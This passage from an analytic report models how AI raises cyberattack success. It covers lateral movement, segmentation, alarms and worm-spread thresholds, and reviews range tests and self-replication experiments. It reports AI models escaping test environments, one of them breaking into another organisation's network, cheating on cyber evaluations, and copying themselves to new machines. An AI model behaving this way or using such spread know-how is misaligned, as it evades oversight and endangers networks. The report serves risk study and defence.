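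Most likely values are especially misleading when multiplied. Murray and colleagues warn that combining them across experts and factors is "statistically unsound", and their own results show how large the error can be. With late-2025 AI, the product of the simulated experts' most likely values for all nine steps is about 11 percent, but the most likely chance of success in the full simulation, which accounts for the lopsided ranges, is only 1.6 percent. At saturation, the corresponding figures are 14 and 4.4 percent. The baseline's 6.4 percent is also a product of most likely values, so comparing it with the simulated 1.6 percent would wrongly suggest that AI had made attackers much less likely to succeed.

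The same problems arise in nuclear safety, where the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called the definition of importance "somewhat arbitrary" and noted that different measures give different insights. It recommended that the experts who classify a plant's components also see the results of alternative methods. For attack chains, this would mean ranking the steps separately by surprisal share, attribution share and extra victims, and trusting a ranking more if it holds on all three.

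### More than one way through

A chain treats each step as a single gate, but attackers often have several ways to pass it. If routes A and B are independent and an attacker can try both, the step fails only when both fail:

P(step) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

At the segmented firm, a second route quickly weakens the bottleneck. In this table, the original route past the firm's internal barriers still works 5 percent of the time.

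| Chance that a second route works | Lateral movement overall | Ceiling | Surprisal share | Successful attacks out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second route | 5% | 20 | 56% | 10 |
| 5% | 9.8% | 10.3 | 50% | 19 |
| 20% | 24% | 4.2 | 38% | 47 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 1.9 | 22% | 103 |

A second route that works half the time removes most of the protection, even though the barrier on the first route is as strong as before. AI could therefore create a threshold effect by making a new route practical, without getting better at the old one. An evaluator who tested models only on the old route would miss the effect.

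When an attacker has alternative routes, the most reliable one matters most, as Rausand shows, whereas in a chain the least reliable step does. If two routes work 5 and 20 percent of the time, closing the worse one reduces the attacker's overall chance of success from 24 to 20 percent, while closing the better one reduces it to 5 percent.

SaferAI's ransomware model already has alternative routes at privilege escalation, where an attacker can exploit a software flaw or obtain stored passwords. If the two routes were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have to work only 45 percent of the time for the step to reach its 70 percent baseline. An AI that helped with just one of them could still remove the whole bottleneck, because the step is certain to succeed if either route always works.

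The formula sometimes overstates an attacker's chance of success. Trying one route may alert the defenders and rule out the other. Murray and colleagues treat this as a choice between routes, so the attacker's chance of success is that of the route they pick. Routes may also fail together because the same defence blocks both. Two routes that each work half the time give a 75 percent chance of success if they are independent, but only 50 percent if they always succeed or fail together.

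Another error is to treat two versions of an attack as separate chains when they share most of their steps. Suppose the baseline attacker gains a second, equally good way to move through the network. Lateral movement then succeeds 88 percent of the time, and the whole attack succeeds 8.6 percent of the time. Combining two complete chains, each with a 6.4 percent chance of success, would give 12.4 percent. That figure is too high because it also assumes the attacker can start again from outside after failing to get in. Murray and colleagues therefore calculate shared steps only once.

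Analysts can draw all the routes as an attack tree, a diagram that marks where an attacker needs all of several steps and where any one is enough. In *How hard can it be?*, Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2024) automatically generated such trees for every attack campaign in MITRE's catalogue of business-network attacks. They weighted each technique by how often attackers had used it for a given tactic. These weights help show which routes attackers prefer, but MITRE does not record how often a technique succeeds. If attackers used one technique in 77 percent of campaigns and another in 2 percent, the rarer one might still work almost every time.

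The SaferAI team decided against full attack trees because a tree describes one particular network, data at that level of detail are scarce, and experts would have had to estimate far more numbers. Instead, the team asked experts for a single probability of success at most steps and left them to consider the possible routes. The 65 percent estimate for lateral movement therefore allows for some alternative routes. The estimates with AI allow for routes that no attacker has yet found practical only if the experts thought of them.

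## Whether attacker skill or network design limits lateral movement

In SaferAI's ransomware baseline, about a third of the attackers who reach lateral movement fail at it. If they lack skill, a better AI model could help them succeed, but it could do much less if the victim designed its network so that attackers can't reach anything useful from one compromised machine. SaferAI's experts disagreed about which explanation is right, and evidence from 2026 bears on several of their reasons.

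### What the experts thought

The simulated experts hardly differed on this step. Murray and colleagues report that all of them named network segmentation as a barrier AI could not overcome at any level of capability. The experts thought the 65 percent baseline suggested that attackers already use most of the paths a network leaves open. They attributed the remaining failures to victims isolating their important machines, which a better choice of technique does not overcome. They expected AI to help somewhat by surveying networks systematically, writing scripts and fixing errors, but their most likely estimate rose no higher than 71 percent.

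The human experts' estimates differed widely. Sceptics thought simple moves between machines might be easy for a model, but outperforming skilled human attackers would be very hard. Others noted that the hardest Cybench puzzles take a person hours of trial and error and long chains of reasoning, and thought a model that could automate such work might help an intruder a great deal. Some warned that trial and error raises alarms, so they expected the benefit to depend on the attacker's sophistication, with weaker groups gaining more.

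AI could increase harm without meeting the sceptics' standard. If it only matched skilled people at lateral movement, attackers' chance of success would not change, but AI would take over work that now needs a person at the keyboard. SaferAI bases its figure of 200 attempts a year per group mainly on that need for a person, so groups could cause more harm by making more attempts.

A short formula helps to separate the two explanations for failure:

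P(lateral movement) = P(a usable path exists) × P(attacker finds and uses it, given that it exists)

Network design mainly determines whether a path exists, and skill determines whether the attacker finds it. SaferAI estimated only the probability of both together, 65 percent, which is consistent with very different probabilities for each.

| Networks with a usable path | How often attackers find it without AI | Lateral movement with perfect skill | Successful attacks out of 2,000, with perfect skill |
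|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 100% | 65% | 128 |
| 71% | 92% | 71% | 140 |
| 80% | 81% | 80% | 157 |
| 95% | 68% | 95% | 187 |

If no amount of skill can raise the success rate above the simulated experts' 71 percent, attackers without AI already find more than nine in ten of the paths that exist. Perfect skill would then add 12 successful attacks to the baseline's 128. If 95 percent of networks have a usable path, perfect skill would add 59.

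The simulated experts' argument fits badly with the small firms they were considering. In explaining recovery costs, they said that these firms have limited segmentation and that an intruder with administrator rights already reaches most critical systems. The human panel agreed that most small firms do little to divide their networks. If so, isolated machines can't explain most of the failures, and the bottom row of the table is probably more accurate than the second.

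The argument works better for large firms and utilities, which are more likely to have internal barriers. These barriers may stop most criminals, but "at any level of capability" is too strong because some skilled attackers have got past them. In two of SaferAI's nine scenarios, a state team crosses from a power utility's office network into the systems that control the electricity supply, and Murray and colleagues cite a 2017 campaign as a precedent for that crossing.

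### How segmentation, logins and alarms work

Suppose a firm has 100 machines on one network. An intruder on any of them can try to connect to the other 99. If the firm divides the network into five equal parts and blocks all traffic between them, the intruder can reach only the 19 other machines in the same part.

Few firms could work that way, though. Staff in every part need shared files, every machine needs updates and backups, and administrators have to manage all of it. The firm therefore has to allow some connections between the parts. If one backup server can connect to all five, an intruder who takes over that server may again be able to reach the whole firm.

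Segmentation limits which machines can connect to each other, while credentials, such as passwords and digital keys, determine what a user may do after connecting. Firms often let one administrator's credentials work on many machines because this saves effort, so a network that tightly restricts traffic can still do little to restrict where a login works. An intruder who obtains these credentials can move between machines over permitted connections and look much like the administrator, without needing a software flaw. Many companies manage accounts through Microsoft's Active Directory, and someone who gains the highest rights there controls most of what it manages.

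Detection works differently, because it limits how many mistakes an intruder can make. Software on the machines and sensors on the network look for unusual behaviour, and people or automated systems respond, for example by disconnecting a machine or cancelling a login. Suppose each try at reaching another machine succeeds with probability s, and each failed try has a probability d of getting the intruder thrown out. Then:

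P(reaching the machine before removal) = s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × d)

| Chance that a try succeeds | Nobody watching | 1% of failures lead to removal | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 67% | 29% | 9% |
| 10% | 100% | 92% | 69% | 36% |
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 95% | 83% |

On an unwatched network, an attacker who succeeds once in 50 tries is as sure to get through as one who succeeds half the time, but takes longer. Skill matters more when defenders can remove the intruder, especially when the intruder has to move several times. If 5 percent of failed tries lead to removal, an attacker who succeeds in a tenth of tries has a 16 percent chance of completing five moves, compared with 78 percent for one who succeeds in half.

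The experts who valued trial and error and those who worried about alarms could therefore both be right, but about different networks. The table also gives some support to the threshold view, because a rise in skill could raise success from 9 to 83 percent on a closely watched network while making no difference to the final outcome on an unwatched one.

Experts also disagreed about whether speed would help intruders with privilege escalation. Some thought it would, because the step carries a high risk of detection, while others thought speed matters little against automated defences. The benefit of speed depends on how long defenders take to respond. A system that disconnects a machine at the first alarm allows a fast attacker no more tries than a slow one. If a person needs an hour to respond, an attacker who makes ten tries in that hour, each with a 2 percent chance of success, has an 18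 percent chance of moving on. An AI agent that makes 200 tries in the same hour has a 98 percent chance.

### Results from undefended networks

In early 2025, language models could not attack sizeable networks without help. In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks*, Singer and colleagues tested leading models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. No model fully succeeded on any of them when it had to write every command itself. The researchers then added software that turned general instructions, such as "scan the network", into working commands, and models succeeded on nine of the ten. The models evidently knew roughly what to do but could not carry it out reliably.

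The most detailed results since then come from AISI's cyber ranges. The Last Ones has 32 steps, divided into nine milestones. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the model has to steal credentials, move between machines and then take data from a protected internal database. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI describes both as small, undefended networks that the attacker can already access, so they test what happens after initial access. The table also includes Zero Energy, the hardened range AISI used later in the year.

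| Range | Model | Runs | Compute per run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-4o | 10 | 10 million tokens | 1.7 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | Up to 100 million tokens | 16 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 10 | Up to 100 million tokens | 22 steps on average; 3 runs complete |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 10 | Up to 100 million tokens | 6 runs complete |
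| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 10 | Up to 100 million tokens | 3 runs complete |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 10 | Up to 100 million tokens | 3 runs complete |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 | $429 (median) | 11 runs complete |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | $168 (median) | 12 runs complete |

These results indicate that models can keep up hours of trial and error. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and finds that average progress rises steadily with the logarithm of the compute a model may use. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent and required no particular skill from the person running the test. An attacker can therefore make a model more persistent by paying for more compute.

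A less skilled model can get further by running longer, but this takes much more compute. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 steps on average with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million, so a tenfold increase in compute added roughly six steps. At that rate, completing the remaining 16 steps would take about 500 times the larger budget. Claude Mythos Preview finished three of its ten runs without any increase in the budget.

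The true cost for the older model would probably be even higher, because the later steps take more work. The best run in the comparison of seven models completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those steps would take a human expert only six of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. (AISI later put the total at 20 hours.) Average step counts therefore make models look closer to finishing than they are.

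No security staff watched any of these networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* adds that models were not penalized for actions that would have triggered alarms. This sets d to zero in the detection formula, so a model with enough compute can recover from almost any number of mistakes. The same run might end after a few minutes on a network where staff were responding to alarms.

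The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also provide little evidence about whether a real network has a usable path. AISI explains that its experts arrange each range's machines, services and weaknesses into a chain, so there is always a way through. High scores are strong evidence that lack of skill no longer stops the best models on a weak network, but they can't refute the claim that some networks have no path to find. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some completed steps may reflect weaknesses in the test that a real network would not have.

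It is less clear whether AI is better than the best people. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that the leading human team solved more puzzles than the leading AI team in the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a hacking competition. Seventeen of the 25 highest-placed teams included AI agents, which does not suggest that weaker attackers benefit most. However, strong teams may have been more willing to use agents, and competition puzzles are a poor guide to work inside a company's network.

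### What a stolen login is worth

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consulting firm Booz Allen, tested the same stages on what it calls a live, defended network run with Active Directory. Each of 18 American and Chinese models controlled an attacking machine, issuing one command at a time without extra software to guide it. The models attacked both with and without a stolen employee login. Booz Allen scored them from network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensors, so a model got no credit for merely claiming success.

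| Furthest stage reached | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Did not get in | 1 |
| Initial access | 6 |
| Stable foothold | 1 |
| Obtaining credentials | 2 |
| Privilege escalation | 0 |
| Lateral movement | 4 |
| Full control of the network | 4 |

Of the 17 models that got in, nine stopped before gaining higher permissions. The other eight gained them and moved to other machines. Lateral movement was rarely the obstacle in this test. Models had trouble earlier, in keeping their access and obtaining credentials, and later, in turning access to several machines into control of all of them.

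Claude Mythos took full control of the network in every attempt that started with an employee's stolen login, and it was the only model to succeed without one. The other three models that reached full control must have done so only with the login. An attacker's success therefore depends on what a firm's accounts allow as well as on the attacker's skill.

By October 28, the index covered 30 models, and three had reached what Booz Allen (2026) calls autonomous frontier capability. Claude Opus 5 gained full administrative control in every attempt under both conditions. The highest attack execution score among Chinese models rose from 47 to 70, compared with 86 among American models. GLM-5.3-Flash, the Chinese model that scored 70, can run on a user's own computer without anyone monitoring it.

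The index measures skill less reliably than its ranking suggests. Booz Allen does not give the size of the network, the computing budget or the number of times it repeated each test, so "every attempt" could mean three runs or thirty. Some models refused to attack, which lowers their scores but does not show that they lack ability. And when the firm gave Claude Sonnet 5, ranked 15th of 18, software that connected it to tools and kept it on task, it rivalled Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* treats this as the finding that undercuts the ranking. The result also agrees with what Singer and colleagues found a year and a half earlier. A model that stalls on its own may be able to finish with one added piece of supporting software.

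### Barriers with gaps in them

The simulated experts wrote that AI cannot overcome *properly implemented* isolation. That qualification makes their claim nearly true by definition, since isolation with no gaps leaves no path for anyone to find. Whether isolation stops AI in practice depends on how often real barriers have gaps and whether better models find gaps that people miss.

Zero Energy could have helped show whether attacker skill or network design limits lateral movement, but a mistake in the setup let the models reach internal systems directly. The mistake is still informative, because AISI's specialists left an opening between parts of the network after spending five months on it, even though it was small and designed to resist attack. An ordinary company has a larger network, changes it constantly and has less time to check it.

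Over two weeks, AISI staff also used leading models to search for such mistakes in a test version of the institute's cloud research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. This suggests that better models weaken the protection segmentation is meant to provide, at least where its owner has not already looked for gaps. Defenders can respond by closing the gaps they find, which removes those paths for attackers of every skill level.

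Some gaps come from earlier attacks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model building on the progress of a different model, which saved time and money. If a firm only partly cleans up after an intrusion, the next attacker may start inside barriers that would otherwise have stopped them.

A capable enough attacker can also create a path, because the devices and programs that enforce segmentation have flaws too. Design and skill are therefore hard to separate, since more networks have a usable path when the attacker is better at discovering unknown flaws. OpenAI based its Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra on this ability, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a smaller example, in which an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment and read files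 beyond it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. A model also cannot reach a machine that has no network connection to the rest of the firm, however many firewall flaws it finds, unless someone physically carries the attack to it.

Developers' published tests concentrate on software flaws and cover lateral movement less. For example, the capability tests in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 are ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym, none of which is a network range. This makes it harder to tell whether a new model is better at crossing barriers inside a network or only at breaking individual programs.

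### Avoiding detection

Irregular's results suggest that these abilities do not all improve together. Irregular tested the same two models that showed the sharp break on Zero Energy, using its suite of 22 short challenges in three areas.

| Area | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading defences | 51% | 52% |

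GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. It never failed in the other two areas, so the two challenges it did not solve must have been about evasion. The suite is too small for a difference of one percentage point to be meaningful, but a large improvement should have been visible.

These figures also help to explain the gap between the two models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy, although it already succeeded at 94 percent of Irregular's simulated network attacks and reached lateral movement in Booz Allen's test. The larger gains, both in this suite and in Irregular's tests on real software, were in finding and exploiting flaws, so Sol's weakness on Zero Energy was probably in those skills rather than in moving between machines. If so, the clearest threshold effect of 2026 came from a different ability than the one SaferAI's human panel expected to matter.

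There is little evidence about networks with people defending them, apart from the AISI test that Csernatoni and Pawlak mention, in which Claude Mythos Preview struggled. Booz Allen calls its network defended. The network had intrusion sensors, which help stop an attack only if someone or something responds to them, but the firm describes using them to verify scores.

Booz Allen reports that coordinated measures, including deception, reduced AI attackers' success by more than 95 percent in its own testing. The Next Web points out that nobody has independently verified this figure, and that Booz Allen launched a product for disrupting autonomous attacks alongside the index.

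Consider a model that needs five moves and succeeds in half its tries at each. By a rough calculation, defenders relying on alarms alone would have to evict it after more than 80 percent of its failed tries to cut its overall success rate to 5 percent. Decoys could achieve the same with fewer alarms by making more tries fail. The claimed figure is therefore possible, but it requires defences that few small firms have, and attackers would adapt once decoys became common.

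So far, there is less evidence that models can overcome detection than that they can overcome the other limits, partly because nobody has tested it well. RAND recommends that evaluations include active defenders, and AISI said in April that it would build ranges with monitoring and real-time response. Until results from such tests exist, a model that sets off every alarm can get the same perfect score as one that avoids detection.

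### Lateral movement in real intrusions

Real intrusions face defenders, which ranges lack, but investigators see only part of each intrusion. The best account of lateral movement is Anthropic's own report from November 2025, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Once the group's human operators approved, the AI collected credentials inside the victims' networks, tested which systems each credential opened, and used them to move further into the networks.

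That account fits the view that logins matter more than unusual skill. The group relied mostly on widely available tools, and the AI moved through the networks using the victims' own accounts. It also made mistakes that a quiet intruder would avoid, sometimes reporting credentials that did not work, and people still had to check its results. In the formula, such errors lower the chance that an attempt succeeds and give defenders more failures to notice, so more reliable models should do better in the same networks.

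According to Booz Allen, an AI model left its test environment and broke into another organisation's production network in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI has since tightened its controls on training and testing.

Attackers are also using AI for lateral movement more often. Anthropic analysed actors using AI for cyber operations over a year and labelled 33 percent medium risk or higher in the first half and 56 percent in the second. The growth was concentrated among actors who used AI for activities such as lateral movement and stealing credentials. But Anthropic's scoring gives those activities the most weight, so an increase in them automatically raises the risk labels. The figures are based on what attackers ask AI to do and give little evidence of how often it works.

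In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker quickly took over the whole network at about 3 percent of the organisations entered. In the ransomware baseline, 39 percent of attackers who get their code running go on to gain higher permissions, find the valuable systems and take control of further machines. The two figures measure different things, because control of a whole network is a harder goal and the PaperCut attacker may have tried for it at only some of the victims. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that breaking in at scale is currently much easier to automate than taking over the rest of the network. The figures do not show whether barriers, alarms or the agents' own limits stopped the other intrusions, and there is often no public record of why an attack stalled inside a network.

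## How an intrusion spreads from machine to machine

SaferAI's ransomware baseline gives lateral movement a single probability of 65 percent, regardless of how many machines the attacker has to cross. Intruders often need several moves, for example from an employee's laptop to a shared server, then to an administrator's machine, then to the backups. If every move has to succeed, small gains in the chance of success at each move compound, as they do over the steps of a whole attack. A single probability can obscure this effect.

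### Five moves instead of one

If the moves are independent and equally hard, then:

P(whole path) = P(one move)^(number of moves)

| Moves needed | Path succeeds, at 65% per move | Path succeeds, at 90% per move | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 90% | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 42% | 81% | 1.9 times |
| 3 | 27% | 73% | 2.7 times |
| 5 | 12% | 59% | 5.1 times |
| 10 | 1.3% | 35% | 26 times |

If an improvement in skill makes each move 38 percent more likely to succeed, a path of five moves becomes five times as likely to succeed. In the baseline's 2,000 attempts, successful attacks would rise from 23 to 116 if the other eight steps stayed the same.

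This is consistent with the ceiling on what one step can add. The ceiling is a factor of 8.6 for a path that succeeds 12 percent of the time and 1.54 for one that succeeds 65 percent of the time, so it matters whether the baseline's 65 percent refers to the whole path or to a single move. If it refers to the whole path, as the baseline's definition implies, each of five moves already succeeds about 92 percent of the time and AI can add little. But someone asked for one number for lateral movement may well think of a single move. In that case the baseline overstates how often attackers succeed today and understates how much a better model could help them.

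Real moves are seldom independent, since a password that opens one server often opens the next, and this weakens the effect. Suppose a method that has worked once works again 80 percent of the time, and when it fails, the attacker finds a new one with the original probability of success. The five-move path then succeeds 49 percent of the time at the lower level of skill and 83 percent at the higher one, only a 1.7-fold gain. Most of the fivefold gain came from assuming that the attacker starts afresh on every machine. That assumption is closest to the truth in well-run networks, where each part has its own logins and barriers, so repeated moves are most likely to produce a threshold effect there.

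### When every machine becomes a new starting point

The path calculation follows one intruder towards one goal, and a single failure ends the attack. Spread works differently if the attacker uses every compromised machine to attack others, because a failure in one place leaves the rest running. Epidemiologists describe this with a branching model. Each compromised machine can reach k others and takes over each of them with probability p, so it produces kp new ones on average. If kp is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last and the spread dies out. Counting the first machine:

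average total = 1 ÷ (1 − kp)

If kp is above 1, the spread can keep growing until it runs out of machines. The table uses k = 5. Its last two columns assume a very large network in which each machine can reach five others chosen at random.

| Success per target (p) | New machines per machine (kp) | Average total | Chance that the spread takes off | Share of the network it then reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
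| 10% | 0.5 | 2 machines | 0% | – |
| 15% | 0.75 | 4 machines | 0% | – |
| 19% | 0.95 | 20 machines | 0% | – |
| 25% | 1.25 | Depends on network size | 45% | 37% |
| 50% | 2.5 | Depends on network size | 96% | 89% |

Raising p from 15 to 25 percent crosses the threshold. In a network of 1,000 machines, the average number compromised would rise from four to roughly 170, but someone who measured only p would see an increase of just two-thirds.

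Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee an outbreak. At p = 25 percent, more than half of intrusions still die out, often because the first machine fails against all five of its targets. The share of the network reached also rises continuously from the threshold instead of jumping, so at p = 21 percent, an intrusion that takes off reaches only about 9 percent of the network. Total harm across many firms with differently connected networks would rise even more smoothly.

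### How the network moves the line

The epidemic threshold is the value of p at which spread becomes self-sustaining. When all machines have the same number of connections, it is 1 ÷ k, or 20 percent in the example. Uneven connections can lower it a great deal. If the machines that can reach many others are also, in the same proportion, the ones that many others can reach, the spread soon finds them, and:

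epidemic threshold = average of k ÷ average of k²

Suppose nine in ten machines can each reach two others and the tenth can reach 32. The average is still five, but the threshold falls from 20 percent to just under 5 percent. A few administrators' machines with access to everything can therefore matter more than the average.

Real networks can also be safer than their averages suggest. Powell (2019), in *The epidemiology of lateral movement*, mapped a Windows network of about 3,400 systems, drawing a link wherever an administrator account stored on one system could log in to another. The average system had 2.6 links, enough for wide spread under the simple rule. But an intruder who could use every link would reach only 2.9 other systems from the average starting point, because a large share of the links ended at the same two machines and most chains were short.

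Powell then added the credentials that administrators leave behind on machines they have logged in to. The average number of links rose to 152 and the average reach to 373 systems, with no change in the attacker's skill. Where the intruder starts matters just as much. Only 35 of roughly 2,000 local administrator accounts could reach a machine that held one of these leftover credentials. An intruder would be stuck at most starting points but could go on to take thousands of systems from a few.

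An attack graph captures such differences by using a map of the network instead of the averages. Each point is a machine or a weakness, and each arrow shows what an attacker who holds one point can try next. *Pricing Cyber Risks Over Modern Networks via Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Zhang, Xu and Zhao, 2025) assigns a probability to every arrow and calculates the chance that an attacker reaches each point by any route. The number of routes grows so quickly that exact calculation is impractical for large networks. Accurate probabilities are also scarce. *AI on Small and Noisy Data Is Ineffective for ICS Cyber Risk Management* (Lemiesa, Pal and Siegel, 2025) found, in simulations of a small industrial network, that small errors in the probabilities made intruders much harder to detect. Attack graphs are probably more reliable for finding paths that a firm should close than for estimating how often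 an attack will succeed.

Segmentation lowers k, the number of machines within reach. If a firm in the branching example cuts k from five to three, kp falls from 1.25 to 0.75 and the average intrusion shrinks back to four machines. The drop below the threshold is as steep as the rise above it, but a defensive measure has to be strong enough to bring kp below 1. On Powell's network, barring local accounts from logging in remotely cut one well-placed system's reach from 80 other systems to three, but another's only from 80 to 67. Protecting administrators' leftover credentials reduced the average reach only from 373 systems to 270.

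If defenders detect and isolate each compromised machine halfway through its attempts, they halve kp. If one discovery instead exposes the whole intrusion, as Powell assumes, spreading widely is risky for the attacker. With a 10 percent chance of discovery at each new machine, defenders have a 27 percent chance of catching the intruder by the third machine and an 88 percent chance by the twentieth. A person looking for one particular server can stop early, but a program built to spread runs this risk at every new machine.

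### From one organisation to many

Spreading within one organisation mainly raises an attack's chance of success and the damage per success. The organisation's size caps both, and the worst outcome is the loss of every machine it owns. A worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human input, can continue into other organisations. The ransomware formula handles worms badly because it estimates the number of victims from the number of attempts, and a single launch of a worm may produce hundreds of thousands of victims.

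Worms are much older than AI agents. According to Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, the Morris worm of 1988 was one of the disasters that showed the internet needed security rules. In 2017 WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage later that year. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out that both 2017 worms exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for months. They add that every such worm carried a fixed set of attacks, so defenders could stop it by patching a fixed set of flaws.

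AI could change this by letting a worm work out a different attack for each machine. Suppose each machine can reach ten others, and 8 percent of machines have a particular flaw. A worm that exploits only that flaw has a kp of 0.8 and dies out. Now suppose an AI-driven worm can try five flaws, each equally common and independent of the others, but succeeds only half the time when a flaw is present. Its kp is about 1.8, so it spreads, because having more ways in outweighs its lower reliability. If everyone fixes one of the five flaws, kp is still about 1.5, so that update alone doesn't stop the worm.

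### Experiments with self-copying models

AISI tested seven leading models in 2025 and found that none could perform every step of copying itself to new machines. By May 2026, some models could do the whole sequence in simple conditions. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the AI safety organisation Palisade Research asked models to break into a server, copy an AI model onto it and get the copy running. The table shows how far three generations of Claude Opus got, excluding runs in which the model refused.

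| Stage reached | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control of the server | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| AI model copied across | 22% | 86% | 97% |
| Copy started | 11% | 70% | 94% |
| Copy answering requests | 6% | 16% | 81% |

Overall success rose from 6 to 81 percent in nine months, and none of the increase came from better hacking. Opus 4 already took over the server every time but usually failed to move the model and start it. An evaluator who tested only break-ins would have seen a perfect score in May 2025 and no change afterwards. The steps left out of such a test determined the outcome here, although they were installation steps and the task was far easier than a real attack.

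Claude models can't access their own weights, the numbers that make up a model, so they copied an openly available model, Qwen. Qwen models could copy themselves, and the most successful, Qwen3.6-27B, did so in 33 percent of runs on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU). In one demonstration, it spread through three more machines in different countries in under three hours. Each copy attacked the next machine, and the researchers gave only the first instruction.

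However, the researchers had planted one flaw in each server, which had no defences and held login details that the model could find once inside. They also directed each copy to its next target. At a 33 percent success rate per target, a copy would need more than three such servers within reach for the spread to sustain itself, and each server would need a suitable GPU and enough storage. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Palisade's public simulator, described in The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, extrapolates from the measured success rates to the real world, so its results depend heavily on how many suitable targets exist.

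Guan and colleagues released a worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows systems and smart devices, and let each run continue for seven days without intervening. The worm used an openly available model from 2025 that fits on one GPU. On average, it gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines per run and copied itself to 20.4, in chains of up to seven generations. It also used published advisories to exploit three flaws that became public after the model's training ended.

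Only 44 percent of single attempts gained administrator rights. The others usually failed because the model chose a sensible attack but made mistakes in the code. New copies tried again where earlier ones had failed, and they shared any passwords they found, so success on one machine made later moves easier. Even so, the number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, and the infection took about five days to reach half the network. In a simple branching model, early growth should speed up because every new copy also attacks, so the extra copies evidently did not add speed in proportion to their number.

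The worm also had a lot of help. The researchers wrote software that guided the model through each stage, gave it relevant advice and handled most of the copying. They started the worm on a machine inside the network. In the main experiment, a shared pool of GPUs ran the model for all the worm's copies. In a separate test, the worm succeeded in setting up the model on a captured GPU machine in 69 percent of 32 attempts. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could reach every other machine, and nothing tried to detect or remove the worm.

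Under those conditions, the experiment could hardly have fallen below the epidemic threshold. With 32 other machines in reach, the threshold is only about 3 percent, and about 39 percent of attempts led to a new copy. If only one machine in 20 had a usable weakness, each copy would have an average of 1.6 vulnerable targets. With one try at each target, kp would be about 0.6 and the worm would die out, but three independent tries would raise kp to about 1.2, and the worm could spread. Repeated attempts could therefore push a worm past the threshold with no gain in skill, provided that nobody notices the failures. The experiment offers little evidence on whether they would go unnoticed, since the team deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accordingly treats the results as better evidence of adaptation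 than of covert operation, and notes that segmentation, updates and cancelled logins still block the worm's paths.

The need for GPUs limits how many machines can run a copy of a model, but that limit may be weakening. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report Anthropic's tests on cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. Small models could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole chain in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match that ability by the end of 2026.

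A Chinese news report by 张 (2026), *AI蠕虫带来网络安全新挑战，或能自主部署、复制并在智能设备间传播*, says that GLM-5.2 spread to all eight simulated devices in four of the five trials. In a separate test, 15 real television boxes together ran a mid-sized model, but at 0.39 tokens per second, or about 43 minutes for 1,000 tokens. Wang Liejun, a security specialist interviewed by 张, thinks that such worms have very limited ability to spread at present but does not regard the long-term warning as alarmist.

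Zhou and Freeman estimate that the number of infected devices would double every few days. At three days per doubling, one device would become about 1,000 in a month and a million in two. That is slower than WannaCry spread and would give defenders time to act. Internet providers could also notice the infections, because each infected device may have to download several gigabytes of model files. But many cheap devices never receive security updates, so providers would have to cut off the infected ones, as well as find them, to stop the spread.

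## Whether a threshold can be forecast before it is crossed

Zhou and Freeman's forecast for small models extends a past trend, as many forecasts of AI capability do. Such forecasts are least reliable near a threshold, where past progress is a poor guide to what comes next. SaferAI instead asked experts how well attackers would do with AI more capable than any that existed at the time, so that a forecast would be ready when such a model arrived.

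### How a score becomes a forecast

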